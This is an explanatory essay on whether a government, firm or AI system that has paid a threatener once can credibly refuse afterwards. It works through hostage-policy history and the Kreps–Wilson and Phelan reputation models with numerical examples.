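# Can an agent that has already conceded to threats credibly adopt a no-concession policy?

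## What a no-concession policy is and why a past concession matters

A no-concession policy is a rule of refusing every threat of a stated kind, whatever the consequences in a particular case. Governments adopt such rules against kidnappers, companies adopt them against extortionists, and designers can try to build one into an AI system. In each case, the reasoning is that people stop making threats that never work. The policy therefore works by changing what other people expect, and an agent that has conceded before starts at a disadvantage because people expect it to concede again.

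Suppose a government has citizens working abroad in a region where an armed group takes hostages for ransom. Two years ago the group took an engineer, and the government paid. The government has since announced that it will never pay again, and the group is deciding whether to take another engineer. The group is the threatener, the party that says it will cause harm unless someone meets its demand. The government is the target, the party that must concede or refuse.

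### Threats, concessions and the scope of a policy

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished threats by the threatener's incentives. A country that says it will fight if attacked is only reporting what it would do anyway. The more interesting kind of threat, and the kind that matters here, promises an act that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out, before or after the event. For example, a kidnapper who kills a hostage gains nothing and brings the police closer. Ellsberg (1968) made the same feature central in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener, who therefore has to overcome the threat's inherent implausibility.

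Extortion also differs from trade. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives conditions for telling them apart, among them that surrender is the extorter's best outcome and leaves the victim worse off than if the extorter had never appeared. A kidnapper meets these conditions, but a contractor who won't build a bridge without payment does not, because a government that hires the contractor at an agreed price is better off for it. The words "of a stated kind" matter in the definition because a government that refused every hard bargain would lose deals it wants.

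A concession is giving the threatener some or all of what it demands. The American no-concession policy on hostages, set out in *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (Obama, 2015), rules out ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes "or other acts of concession". It is meant to remove an incentive for taking Americans hostage and to deny hostage-takers money and people. The directive still allows officials to talk to the kidnappers.

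In practice, it can be unclear what counts as a concession. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper, notes that the American policy does not cover ransoms paid by families and employers, concessions that other governments make to free Americans, or exchanges of prisoners of war. Kidnappers may not make these distinctions. *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (Briggs, 2022) recounts that when the Obama administration negotiated Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl's release from the Taliban in 2014, it argued that he was a prisoner of war and not a hostage. An armed group reading the news could easily have counted the deal as a concession. A target's track record, meaning the past concessions and refusals that observers can see, therefore depends partly on how observers interpret events. They may even see a concession where none was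 made. According to Jenkins's paper, RAND researchers found in the 1970s that when rescuers freed hostages, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that the rescue was a cover story for a payment.

### When a threat is worth making

A small model makes the group's decision precise. Its payoffs come from the version of the chain-store game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). The chain-store game is a standard model of one firm facing a series of potential rivals. Here, a threat takes the place of a rival's entry into the market.

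| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | a (more than 1) |
| Threat, and the target concedes | b (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −(1 − b) | −1 |

The threatener's payoffs from a successful and a failed threat always differ by 1, so one unit on its scale equals the value of the ransom. Suppose the ransom is $1 million and a kidnapping costs the group $200,000 in wages, bribes and risk. Success nets $800,000 and failure loses $200,000. Dividing by the ransom gives b = 0.8 and a loss of 0.2, so b is the share of the ransom left after costs. The target's payoffs use a separate scale: 0 for paying, −1 for refusing and bearing the harm, and a for being left alone. The table doesn't model whether the group would really hurt the hostage, and assigns the target −1 whenever it refuses.

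Now let q be the chance, as the group sees it, that the government refuses. The group's expected gain from a kidnapping is

(1 − q) × b − q × (1 − b) = b − q.

Under the deterrence condition, a threat is worth making only if q, the chance of refusal, is below b. Kreps and Wilson state the equivalent condition that the rival enters when the chance of the incumbent giving way exceeds 1 − b.

With b at 0.8, the group has to think refusal is at least 80% likely before it is deterred. For a less efficient group whose costs are half the ransom, the threshold is 50%. The more profitable the kidnapping, the more likely refusal has to seem. A policy can therefore change what threateners believe and still fail to deter some of them. If the announcement moves everyone's estimate of q from 10% to 60%, it deters the less efficient group but not the efficient one. A policy is credible when threateners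 believe it strongly enough to change what they do, which in this model means that their estimate of q is at least b.

The group would base its estimate mostly on a guess about the government's type, the hidden trait that determines how a target responds to threats. A resolute type always refuses, while a yielding type concedes when refusing would leave it worse off. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the resolute firm has its last two payoffs reversed, so that fighting beats giving way even in the short run. The firm could have costs that outsiders can't see, or its owner might enjoy being tough. The target's reputation is the probability p that observers assign to its being resolute.

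Reputation and the chance of refusal are close relatives, though they are not the same number. A yielding government may sometimes refuse for show, to influence the next group. If it does so with probability r, then

q = p + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose observers see only a 20% chance that a government is the type that never concedes (p = 0.2). If they think that even a yielding government would refuse half the time (r = 0.5), they still expect a refusal with probability q = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. How large r can plausibly be depends on what the government would gain later by refusing now.

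### Why an announcement is not enough

Before any kidnapping, the government wants the group to expect refusal, because being left alone is worth a and every other outcome is worth 0 or less. Once the group holds the engineer, the government can no longer get a. It can get 0 by paying or −1 by refusing, so a yielding government pays. Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

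Kreps and Wilson note that a single round of the game has two equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own move alone. In one of them, the threatener stays away because it expects a fight, so the target never has to act on its vow. They set this equilibrium aside as implausible because the target would have no reason to fight if the threatener went ahead.

A government can break a no-concession pledge that it made in good faith. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In their model, as summarised by Sandler and Arce (2003) in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which sets the odds that a kidnapping fails, and the terrorists then decide whether to attack. The government doesn't know in advance how much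 it will lose by refusing, because it doesn't know whom the terrorists will take. It may make the pledge with an average hostage in mind, then concede when the hostage is valuable enough. Sandler and Arce give the example of Israel, a firm advocate of refusal, which was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists held at Maalot in 1974. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Ronald Reagan declared in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists. His administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986.

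Schelling's solution was to give up the freedom to concede. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes conceding impossible or costly, such as a law, or a delegate with no authority to pay. A public vow can be a weak commitment device. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that someone who announces they will never give in would lose credibility by doing so, which makes their refusal a little more believable. Schelling wrote that the time to show obstinacy is before the threat is made, but the American policy began as a response to one. In March 1973, Palestinian gunmen holding diplomats in Khartoum demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Richard Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian soon afterwards. Nixon's answer, which Briggs describes as seemingly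 off the cuff, then became general policy. It came too late to deter the Khartoum gunmen and could only deter later hostage-takers.

### What one payment changes

The government in the example paid two years ago, and that payment has done at least three separate things.

Each group that heard about the payment has reason to lower p. Sandler and Arce describe an early model of hostage negotiations in which terrorists use the government's past concessions to estimate what it is likely to concede. Groups that had no part in the deal can learn from it too. After Congress sent $1 million to Algiers in the 1790s to free captured ships and crews, pirates from Tripoli demanded a payment of their own, according to War on the Rocks. A quick and generous ransom also makes targets of the payer's relatives, colleagues and compatriots, according to The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*. Kidnappers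 presumably take them to be the same type as the payer.

How much a payment reveals depends on whether the target had already said it wouldn't pay. A government that paid when it had no policy has shown that it pays in the absence of a rule, while one that paid in breach of a policy has shown that it pays even with a rule in place. Schelling was describing the second case when he warned that a concession may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud" and leave the adversary sceptical of any new one. Such a government also has less credibility to lose by breaking its next commitment, so that commitment binds it less.

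The payment also funded and encouraged threateners, which changes b regardless of what anyone thinks of the government's character. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. A high ransom also raises what kidnappers demand next. The Conversation reports that Somali pirates hijacked a few ships a year for decades and settled for low six-figure sums, until nervous negotiators began offering millions to speed things up and piracy escalated into a threat to global trade. Suppose a hijacking costs the pirates $100,000. Then b is 0.5 at a ransom of $200,000 and 0.9 at $1 million. A shipowner who could once deter the pirates by looking 50% likely to refuse now has to look 90% likely, even if the shipowner has truly changed.

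The payment also set a precedent at home. Negotiators often say that a favour for one would have to be a favour for all, which Schelling treats as a useful defence against giving way. Once a government has paid, the next engineer's family can use the same argument to demand payment, asking why their relative is worth less than the last one. Refusing them is harder than it would have been before the payment. Pressure can also come from inside the state. Jenkins's paper notes that in the early 1970s many American diplomats facing dangerous postings felt that their government should take some responsibility for getting them released if they were taken hostage. But a past concession can also discourage another. Jenkins counts among the reasons for refusing that freeing prisoners undermines the courts and raises the question of who is running the country, and a concession that ends in scandal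 may make the next one harder to approve.

### Belief and deterrence are separate questions

Jenkins observes that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may not care. The first two are problems of belief, but making the policy more credible would not deter kidnappers who don't care about it.

In the model, suppose refusal brings the group publicity worth v, on the same scale as the ransom. Its expected gain becomes b − q × (1 − v), and the chance of refusal needed to deter it rises from b to b / (1 − v). With b at 0.5 and v at 0.25, that chance rises from 50% to about 67%. Once v exceeds 1 − b, the group gains from a kidnapping even if refusal is certain. Lapan and Sandler allowed for such groups, which gain from advertising their cause or from martyrdom. Islamic State may have been one. Briggs suggests that it could have gained more from killing its British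 and American hostages than from their ransoms.

Kidnappings can fall even if nobody believes the policy, because the police have got better at catching kidnappers, which makes kidnapping riskier and lowers b. Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers is the most important factor in whether kidnappings decline. Whether threats drop or hold steady after a government announces a new policy is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone believed the announcement. The statistics are also disputed. Brandt, George and Sandler, in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' negotiation successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, while New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

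There are three broad answers to whether the armed group should believe the government's announcement. The first is that it should not, because a resolute government would never have paid, so this one is yielding and nothing it says or does later can show otherwise. The second is that the government can restore its credibility if it refuses enough demands and visibly suffers enough harm for doing so. The third is that observers will revise their view only when they can see a change in the agent itself, such as a new leader, a law that forbids payment, or, for an AI system, a retrained model.

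## Models in which one concession ends a reputation for refusing

Game theory has a precise version of the claim that a single payment permanently ends a reputation for refusing. It began with a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten described in 1978, retold in Trockel (1986), *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain store has branches in twenty towns and one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. If a rival's entry represents a threat, sharing a concession and a price war a refusal, the chain is like a government that faces twenty armed groups in turn.

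### The chain-store paradox

The chain earns 5 in a town where no rival opens, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it fights. Fighting early looks profitable, because a chain that fought the first seven rivals and so deterred the next nine would earn 45 from those sixteen towns, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing in all twenty.

Selten's argument against this plan starts with the last group. No group comes after the twentieth, so the government has nothing to gain by refusing it and will pay. The twentieth group knows this and makes its threat. The nineteenth group can work this out too. Since the government will pay the twentieth group whatever happens now, refusing the nineteenth would leave it worse off without changing what happens next, so it pays the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth group, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this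 backward induction, and here it leads to twenty threats and twenty concessions. Selten called the result a paradox because he found it far more plausible that the chain store would fight at the start and keep most rivals out.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the government's past behavior has little effect on expectations in this game. Even if the government had somehow refused the first nineteen threats, the twentieth group would still expect it to concede. A past concession does no damage either, because everyone was certain from the start that the government was the type that yields, so it had no reputation to lose.

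### A small chance that the target is resolute

Kreps and Wilson changed one thing. In their version, each group begins by giving some small probability p to the government being resolute, and revises p after seeing how the government treats the groups before it. The revision follows three rules:

- If a group makes no threat, p stays where it was.
- If a group makes a threat and the government refuses, p becomes the larger of its old value and bⁿ, where n is the number of groups still to come.
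- If the government concedes, p becomes 0 and stays at 0 whatever the government does afterwards.

Here b is again the share of the ransom left after costs, so a threat is worth making only when the chance of refusal is below b.

The bⁿ arises because a yielding government tries to pass for a resolute one. Suppose only a few groups remain and p is low. If a yielding government always refused, the groups would learn nothing from a refusal, and the next one would threaten anyway. If it never refused, a single refusal would prove that the government was resolute, so a yielding government would gain by refusing once. The only stable arrangement is for it to refuse just often enough that, after a refusal, the next group is indifferent between threatening and staying away. With n groups left, the next one is indifferent when it believes the government is resolute with probability bⁿ.

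### The example stage by stage

Kreps and Wilson trace the game for a government that starts with p = 1/10 when b = 1/2. In the table, "groups left" includes the group now deciding, and the last two rows assume the government has refused every threat so far. The probabilities follow from their formulas.

| Groups left | p beforehand | Chance that a yielding government refuses | Overall chance of refusal | The group's choice | p after a refusal | p after a concession |
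|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | Stays away | 1/10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 7/9 | 8/10 | Stays away | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 4/10 | Threatens | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Indifferent | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Indifferent | – | – |

For most of the game, no group makes a threat. While five or more groups remain, even a yielding government would refuse, because a concession would show every later group that it yields, and the groups know this. With four left, a yielding government would sometimes concede, but the overall chance of refusal is still 80%, well above the 50% needed to deter a threat.

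Threats begin when three groups are left. A yielding government now refuses with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of refusal is 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/3 = 4/10, and the group makes its threat. If the government refuses, p rises to (1/10) / (4/10) = 1/4, the share of the refusal probability that comes from the resolute type. If the government pays, p falls to 0, the two remaining groups both threaten, and the government pays both.

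With three groups left, a yielding government may refuse even though refusing lowers its payoff by 1, because doing so can deter the next group. At p = 1/4 that group is indifferent, and in equilibrium it stays away with probability 1/a. Being left alone is worth a to the government, so refusing gains it a × 1/a = 1 on average, which exactly offsets the loss. If the next group stays away, the government has no occasion to refuse again, so p stays at 1/4, which is too low to deter the last group.

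A reputation of 1/10 is worth a great deal when the series is long. With twenty groups and a = 2, the first seventeen make no threat, which is worth 34 to the government. If the first group threatened by mistake, the government would lose 1 by refusing but would deter the next sixteen groups, for a net gain of 31. If it paid, it would get 0 from that group and from all the rest. Even a reputation of one in a thousand deters groups while more than ten remain. Kreps and Wilson remark that the power of reputation "seems to be positively related to its fragility". The government can be relied on to refuse because it would lose so much by paying once.

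More profitable threats weaken this protection. At b = 0.8, the figure for the efficient kidnappers described earlier, a government with the same 1/10 reputation starts to face threats when ten groups remain instead of three. Impatience can remove the incentive to bluff. With a = 2, a yielding government that gives the next threat less than a third of the weight of the present one concedes the first time anybody threatens it. Groups expect this, so they stay away only if p is above b. A leader who will soon leave office might discount future threats this heavily.

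### When the same group keeps coming back

These results are the same whether twenty groups come once each or one group comes twenty times, provided the government knows what the group stands to gain. Kreps and Wilson also studied a returning group that might be fanatical, meaning that it gains from a kidnapping even when the government refuses. An ordinary group then has a reason to keep threatening after refusals so that it seems fanatical, just as a yielding government has a reason to seem resolute. Each side accepts losses in the hope that the other will give in first. If the government gives in first, the group threatens at every later opportunity and the government concedes every time.

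Both sides' reputations affect which is more likely to give in at the start. In the continuous-time version of the model, with a = 2, b = 1/2 and a 1/10 chance that the government is resolute, the threshold is a chance of about 32% that the group is fanatical. Above that threshold, a government that is not resolute may give in immediately, and its expected gain from the whole contest is zero. Below it, a group that is not fanatical may instead back down immediately.

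### Why later refusals do not help

In Kreps and Wilson's model, once the government has paid, every later group ignores its refusals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, partly explains why. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the probability p that the government is resolute is 1/10, the odds are 1 to 9. With three groups left, a refusal is three times as likely from a resolute government as from a yielding one, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 1/4. A resolute government never pays, so a payment multiplies the odds by zero, and no ordinary evidence can raise them again.

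In equilibrium, a yielding government concedes every time after a concession. A refusal at that point therefore has probability zero under the groups' beliefs and the government's strategy. Bayes' rule can't determine what the groups should believe after such a refusal, because applying it would mean dividing by zero, so the modeller has to choose their beliefs. Kreps and Wilson leave p at 0, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

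They give an alternative that works just as well. Suppose the government paid when three groups were left and then unexpectedly refuses the next one. The last group could raise p from 0 to 1/2, five times the government's original reputation, without breaking the equilibrium. That group would then be indifferent between threatening and staying away, and would stay away with probability 1/a, so the government would on average gain just as much from the refusal as it lost by refusing. The more groups are still to come, the less p can recover. A refusal with ten groups left could raise p only to 1/512, though that is enough to make the next group hesitate.

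In the three-group example, the modeller can't let p rise above 1/2. If it did, the last group would certainly stay away, so a refusal that lost the government 1 would gain it a, which is more than 1. Every yielding government that had conceded would then want to refuse next time, and the groups would have no reason to take the refusal as a sign of resolve. This seems to be the real argument against a reputation being easily restored, and it doesn't depend on anyone being stubborn. An act can restore a reputation only if a yielding government would not gain by copying it. The models therefore rule out restoring a reputation through a refusal that gains the government more than it loses, but they don't show that refusals after a concession can never count.

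The model also leaves open what groups should believe after an early concession. While five or more groups remain, both types of government are supposed to refuse, so Bayes' rule again gives no value for p after a payment. Kreps and Wilson set p to 0 here too, but note that any value below 1/16 would work in their example. If p were 1/20, their rules would have later groups stay away until four remained, instead of three. A government that paid the first of twenty groups would then face one extra threat near the end of the game and otherwise keep its protection. The groups could hold this belief only if they thought a resolute government might occasionally pay by mistake. When four or fewer groups remain, p must drop to 0 after a payment, because yielding governments sometimes pay at that stage and resolute ones never do.

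In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the groups suspect that the government may be following a fixed rule of refusing every threat. A government following that rule cannot pay, so a concession at any stage proves that the rule isn't in force, and no later refusal can undo that proof. The groups then know that the government will pay the last of them, so Selten's backward induction applies again to all the remaining groups. The model also allows for a continuous range of governments, from those that find refusal very painful to those that barely mind it, and a single payment ends the reputation for refusing of any government in that range.

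A government that never concedes, by contrast, needs few refusals to deter further threats. Milgrom and Roberts calculate that if making a threat costs a group at least three-quarters of what a concession would bring, such a government will face at most 4 threats when the groups initially see roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that it follows the fixed rule. The limit is 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion, however many groups there are.

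### What the result depends on

The conclusion of these models depends mainly on three assumptions. First, the government's type never changes, so evidence from the first threat is as relevant to the twentieth threat as to the second. Second, every group sees every payment and refusal without error, and nobody forgets them. Third, a resolute government never pays.

The last of these matters most, because in this kind of model a reputation of zero is very different from a reputation of nearly zero. With b = 1/2 and a hundred groups to come, a government with p = 1/1000 can expect about ninety of them not to threaten it, while a government with p = 0 can expect threats from all hundred. If resolute governments occasionally paid by mistake or because an official acted without authority, a payment would leave p small but positive, which by the same rules would be enough to deter threats for most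 of a long series. This is only suggestive, because the game would have to be solved again with such mistakes included. But the damage seems to be permanent only because observers in the model are certain that a resolute government never pays, and real observers are rarely that certain.

Kreps and Wilson "plead guilty" to building a model in which reputation is easily destroyed. They also suspected that an analyst could derive almost any behaviour from a game like this by choosing the right initial doubts for the groups, and they saw nothing in game theory to settle which doubts to choose. This limits what anyone can infer about a real government from the zero in the table. The zero follows from assuming that observers consider only two hypotheses, "always refuses" and "pays when paying is cheaper".

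It also matters that the series is finite. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends and the government is patient enough, it can deter threats even when everybody knows its type. In one equilibrium, groups make no threats as long as the government has never paid, and after one payment they all threaten and it always pays. One concession still ends the reputation, but only because everyone expects it to. Other equilibria are just as stable. In one of them, the government pays at fixed, widely spaced points in the series and refuses at all others, and the scheduled payments don't damage its reputation with the remaining groups. In theory, then, a policy can survive exceptions that are understood in advance. Milgrom and Roberts regard the number of equilibria as a weakness, since a model that permits so many predicts very little.

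Trockel tried to derive deterrence in Selten's finite game without assuming that rivals are unsure of the chain's character. In this version, the chain decides how it will respond before it learns whether a rival has opened, and the rival chooses without seeing that decision. A rival who believes the chain has decided to fight can then reasonably stay away, and seven price wars in a row give the eighth rival grounds for that belief. Reputation here is a shared expectation about how the game is going, not a belief about a hidden trait. Trockel argues that the order of the decisions makes no difference, because the chain's choice matters only if a rival opens. That seems too generous for a hostage case, because a government that has to choose before the kidnapping can't reconsider once the group is holding the engineer, and the temptation to reconsider was the original problem.

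### When everyone knows that the target is yielding

Selten's induction works only if it is common knowledge that the government is yielding. This means that every group knows it, every group knows that the others know it, the government knows that they know, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which a lack of common knowledge is enough to deter a threat.

Two groups decide in turn whether to threaten a government, in one of three equally likely situations. In situation A, the government always refuses. In situation B, it is yielding, and the first group knows this, but the second group can't tell B from A. In situation C, it is yielding and both groups know it. A yielding government can't tell B from C because it doesn't know whether the second group knows it is yielding. A yielding government gets 1 from each group that leaves it alone, 0 if it concedes to a threat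 and −0.2 if it refuses. The second group gets 0.8 by staying away, 1 from a successful threat and 0 from a failed one.

Suppose the first group threatens a yielding government. If the government pays, the second group sees the payment and threatens too, so the government ends up with 0. If it refuses, it immediately loses 0.2. In C, the second group threatens anyway and collects its payment, which leaves the government with −0.2. In B, the second group still can't tell A from B after the refusal. A threat would succeed half the time and be worth 0.5, which is less than 0.8, so the second group stays away and the government ends up with 0.8. Refusing therefore yields 0.3 on average, which is better than the 0 from paying.

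The first group can foresee all this and makes no threat, even in situation C, where it knows that the government is yielding, the government knows that it knows, and so on. The government would refuse a threat from the first group to deter the second, because it is unsure what the second group knows. Kreps and Wilson add that a government might refuse early threats even when it knows that every group knows it is yielding, to make later groups think it is unaware that they know.

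It therefore matters who knows that a government has paid. A ransom reported on the front pages comes close to creating common knowledge, and Selten's logic can then apply. If the government paid one group quietly and others have only heard rumours, it still has a motive to refuse in front of those others, and even the group it paid has to take that motive into account. Secrecy is still not a safe policy, because the motive depends on others remaining in doubt and disappears if the payment leaks.

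### A pledge never to negotiate with hostage-takers

In Lapan and Sandler's hostage model, the government sets its protective spending before the terrorists decide whether to attack. The model has four possible outcomes: the terrorists don't attack, they attack but fail to take a hostage, they take a hostage and win a concession, or they take a hostage and get nothing. They attack if their expected payoff from doing so is positive.

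According to Sandler and Arce's summary of the findings, a pledge never to negotiate works under four conditions. The terrorists must believe it. The government must know beforehand how much it would lose by refusing, so that no unexpectedly valuable hostage can make it regret the pledge. The terrorists must gain only from concessions, not from publicity or martyrdom. And the government must spend enough on protection to make kidnappings fail. Sandler and Arce call each condition suspect in practice. In *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, Laster (2013) also doubts the protection condition, noting that countries with both a pledge and large security budgets still suffer attacks.

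Suppose, using invented numbers, that a concession is worth 1 to the group, the publicity from a refused kidnapping is worth 0.1, and a botched raid is worth -0.3. A group that is sure the government will concede attacks unless at least 77% of raids fail, whereas a failure rate of 25% is enough to deter a group that is sure the government will refuse. A believed pledge to refuse therefore saves the government a great deal of protective spending, but some protection is still needed because a refused kidnapping brings the group publicity. If even a botched raid brought the group a net gain, for example through martyrdom, neither the pledge nor any amount of protection would deter it.

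The pledge is hard to make credible, and Sandler and Arce say that a government would have to restrict its own discretion, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in. Lapan and Sandler also considered whether reputation could make the pledge credible when incidents repeat. According to Laster, their results suggest that a reputation for never conceding might be worth building, but they do not analyse the repeated game in detail. The hostage model therefore gives conditions under which a pledge deters if it is believed, but offers much less on how a government that has broken its pledge could make the next one credible.

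Nax (2008), in *Modeling Hostage-Taking*, gave both sides hidden types. In Laster's description, the hostage-taker is either a kidnapper, who wants the ransom, or a killer, who murders the hostages even after being paid. A strong government never pays. A weak one would pay a kidnapper but not a killer, since paying a killer saves nobody. A refusal can therefore mean that the government is strong or that it believes it is facing a killer, so refusing a group with a record of murdering hostages does little to improve a government's reputation. A payment, however, shows that the government is weak. This makes it harder for a government that has paid to recover its reputation, because its later refusals may not be signs of strength.

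In Lapan and Sandler's model a payment is ambiguous too, because a government that refuses to pay for most hostages may still pay for an exceptional one. Observers who think this way would conclude from Israel's willingness to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren at Maalot that it would trade for some hostages, but not that it would trade for a captured engineer. Groups that can't seize anyone so valuable would still have reason to expect a refusal, while more capable groups would have learned what kind of hostage to look for.

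## Models in which a lost reputation can be rebuilt

Kreps and Wilson's result that one payment permanently ends a government's reputation depends on three assumptions: the government's type never changes, groups see everything it does, and a resolute government never pays. Later theorists relaxed each of these assumptions, and in many of their models a government that has paid can regain some deterrence by refusing. Most of them were modeling firms and product quality, so some of the results must be adapted before they apply to threats.

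### When a government's type can change

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents a simple version of Phelan's 2006 model. A firm serves a series of customers and chooses high or low effort for each one. The customer, who can't see the effort beforehand, either trusts the firm with a customised order or buys the standard product. High effort for a trusting customer earns the firm 2 and low effort earns it 3, so the firm is always tempted to cheat. Customers trust it only if they think the chance of high effort is at least 1/2. When the model is applied to threats, high effort corresponds to refusing, low effort to conceding, and a trusting customer to a group that stays away. The threshold of 1/2 matches a group whose costs are half the ransom (b = 1/2).

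Phelan added the possibility that the firm is replaced. After each round it survives with probability L, and otherwise a new firm takes over without customers noticing. A share m of new firms always choose high effort. For a government, a replacement could be a new official in charge of hostage cases, or a change of mind in the cabinet that outsiders can't see.

Two rules then govern p, the probability that the government is resolute:

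- After a concession, p becomes (1 − L)m.
- After a refusal, p becomes 2Lp + (1 − L)m, as long as p was no higher than 1/2.

Only a yielding government pays, so after a payment the next group will face a resolute government only if a resolute newcomer has taken over, which has probability (1 − L)m. The second rule doubles p after a refusal because a resolute government always refuses, while a yielding one refuses just often enough to make the overall chance of refusal 1/2. Multiplying by L accounts for the chance that this government has since been replaced, and the last term adds the chance that a resolute newcomer has replaced it.

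Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving each round (L = 0.9) and a fifth of newcomers are resolute (m = 0.2). The table shows what happens after this government makes a concession, assuming it refuses every threat from then on.

| Refusals since the concession | p | Chance that a yielding government refuses the next threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.056 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.121 | 43% |
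| 3 | 0.237 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.447 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0% |

After five refusals, p exceeds 1/2. If types never change (L = 1), the first rule sets p to zero and the second keeps it there, which reproduces Kreps and Wilson's result.

A resolute government is certain to refuse all five threats, but a yielding one that stays in office has only about a 0.3% chance of doing so, which is why the fifth refusal is such strong evidence of resolve. To an observer who doesn't know the government's type, the chance of refusal is 50% in each round, so the chance of five refusals in a row is only 1 in 32.

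Customers return before a firm has fully rebuilt its reputation. For a very patient firm with L = 0.9, Mailath and Samuelson's equations imply that the first customer after a lapse trusts it 44% of the time, and that after a single round of high effort the next customer trusts it for certain. These customers still think the firm is probably not committed to high effort, but they are willing to trust it because the firm has enough to gain from looking committed that the chance of high effort is already 1/2. A government could likewise regain some deterrence well before anyone thought it was probably resolute.

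### From product quality to threats

A firm can show its quality to every customer, but a government can refuse only when somebody threatens it. A round without a threat therefore gives no information about the government's type, but p still moves to Lp + (1 − L)m because the government may have changed. In the example, seven rounds without a threat lower p from 0.825 to just under 1/2, at which point a group may find it worth testing the government again. The same number of rounds raises p from 0.02 to 0.11, after which three refusals are enough instead of five. But rounds without a threat can never raise p above m, and a government that has recently paid is unlikely to get many of them.

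Wiseman (2006), in *Reputation and Impermanent Types*, studied replacement in the chain-store game, with an incumbent that switches at random between a tough type and a weak one. If types change too often, the incumbent can't sustain any reputation for toughness, presumably because its past behaviour is then little evidence of its current type. If types are persistent enough, periods in which rivals enter alternate with periods in which they stay away. Wiseman interprets this to mean that an incumbent has to renew its reputation occasionally. On this view, a government that refuses a run of threats after a concession gains a period without threats, but should expect to be tested again later.

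Another difference is that a firm can profit by cheating whenever a customer trusts it, while a government with a reputation for refusing is tempted to concede only when a group threatens it anyway. Conceding then spares the government the harm of one refusal but risks many later threats. A rebuilt reputation for refusing should therefore be more durable than a rebuilt reputation for quality.

A government needs more refusals to rebuild its reputation when threats are more profitable. If a yielding government refuses just often enough to leave groups with b = 0.8 indifferent between threatening and staying away, each refusal multiplies p by 1/0.8, or 1.25, instead of 2. Starting again from 0.02, the government needs seventeen refusals to push p past 0.8. It needs more refusals both because these groups require more certainty before they stay away and because they learn less from each refusal.

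### When replacement is very rare

A 10% chance of replacement in every round is high, and it would be natural to expect recovery to become hopeless as replacement becomes rare. The refusal rule gives a different answer. With m still at 0.2 and b at 1/2, the number of refusals that carry p past 1/2 rises slowly:

| Chance of replacement per round | p after a concession | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
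| 10% | 0.02 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 11 |
| One in a million | 0.0000002 | 21 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

Each refusal roughly doubles p, so dividing the starting point by ten adds only three or four refusals.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, proved a much more general result. They calculated the least that a long-lived player can earn in any equilibrium, both at the start and after any history that could occur. As replacement becomes rarer and the player more patient, both minimums approach what the player would earn if it could commit outright, provided that patience grows quickly enough relative to the rarity of replacement. Mailath and Samuelson state the condition as (1 − δ) × ln(1 − L) tending to zero, where δ is the weight the player gives to the next round relative to the present one.

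A player can therefore benefit from reputation even after a concession, but only if it cares enough about the future to keep refusing while it rebuilds that reputation. Ekmekci and colleagues note that players meet this condition when they play the game very frequently. A company that receives an extortion demand every week is closer to that case than a government that faces a kidnapping every few years. Eleven refusals might take the company three months and the government several decades.

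### When resolute governments sometimes pay

Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which observers can allow for occasional slips. The observers assume each type of player chooses its actions with fixed frequencies and compare those frequencies with the player's record. Only the number of refusals and concessions matters, not their order.

Suppose groups that make threats think a government is either firm, refusing 95% of threats, or soft, refusing 50%. A soft government is ten times as likely to pay, so a payment divides the odds that the government is firm by 10. A refusal multiplies those odds by 1.9, so four refusals more than cancel one payment. If a firm government pays only once in a thousand threats, a payment divides the odds by 500, but nine refusals still cancel it.

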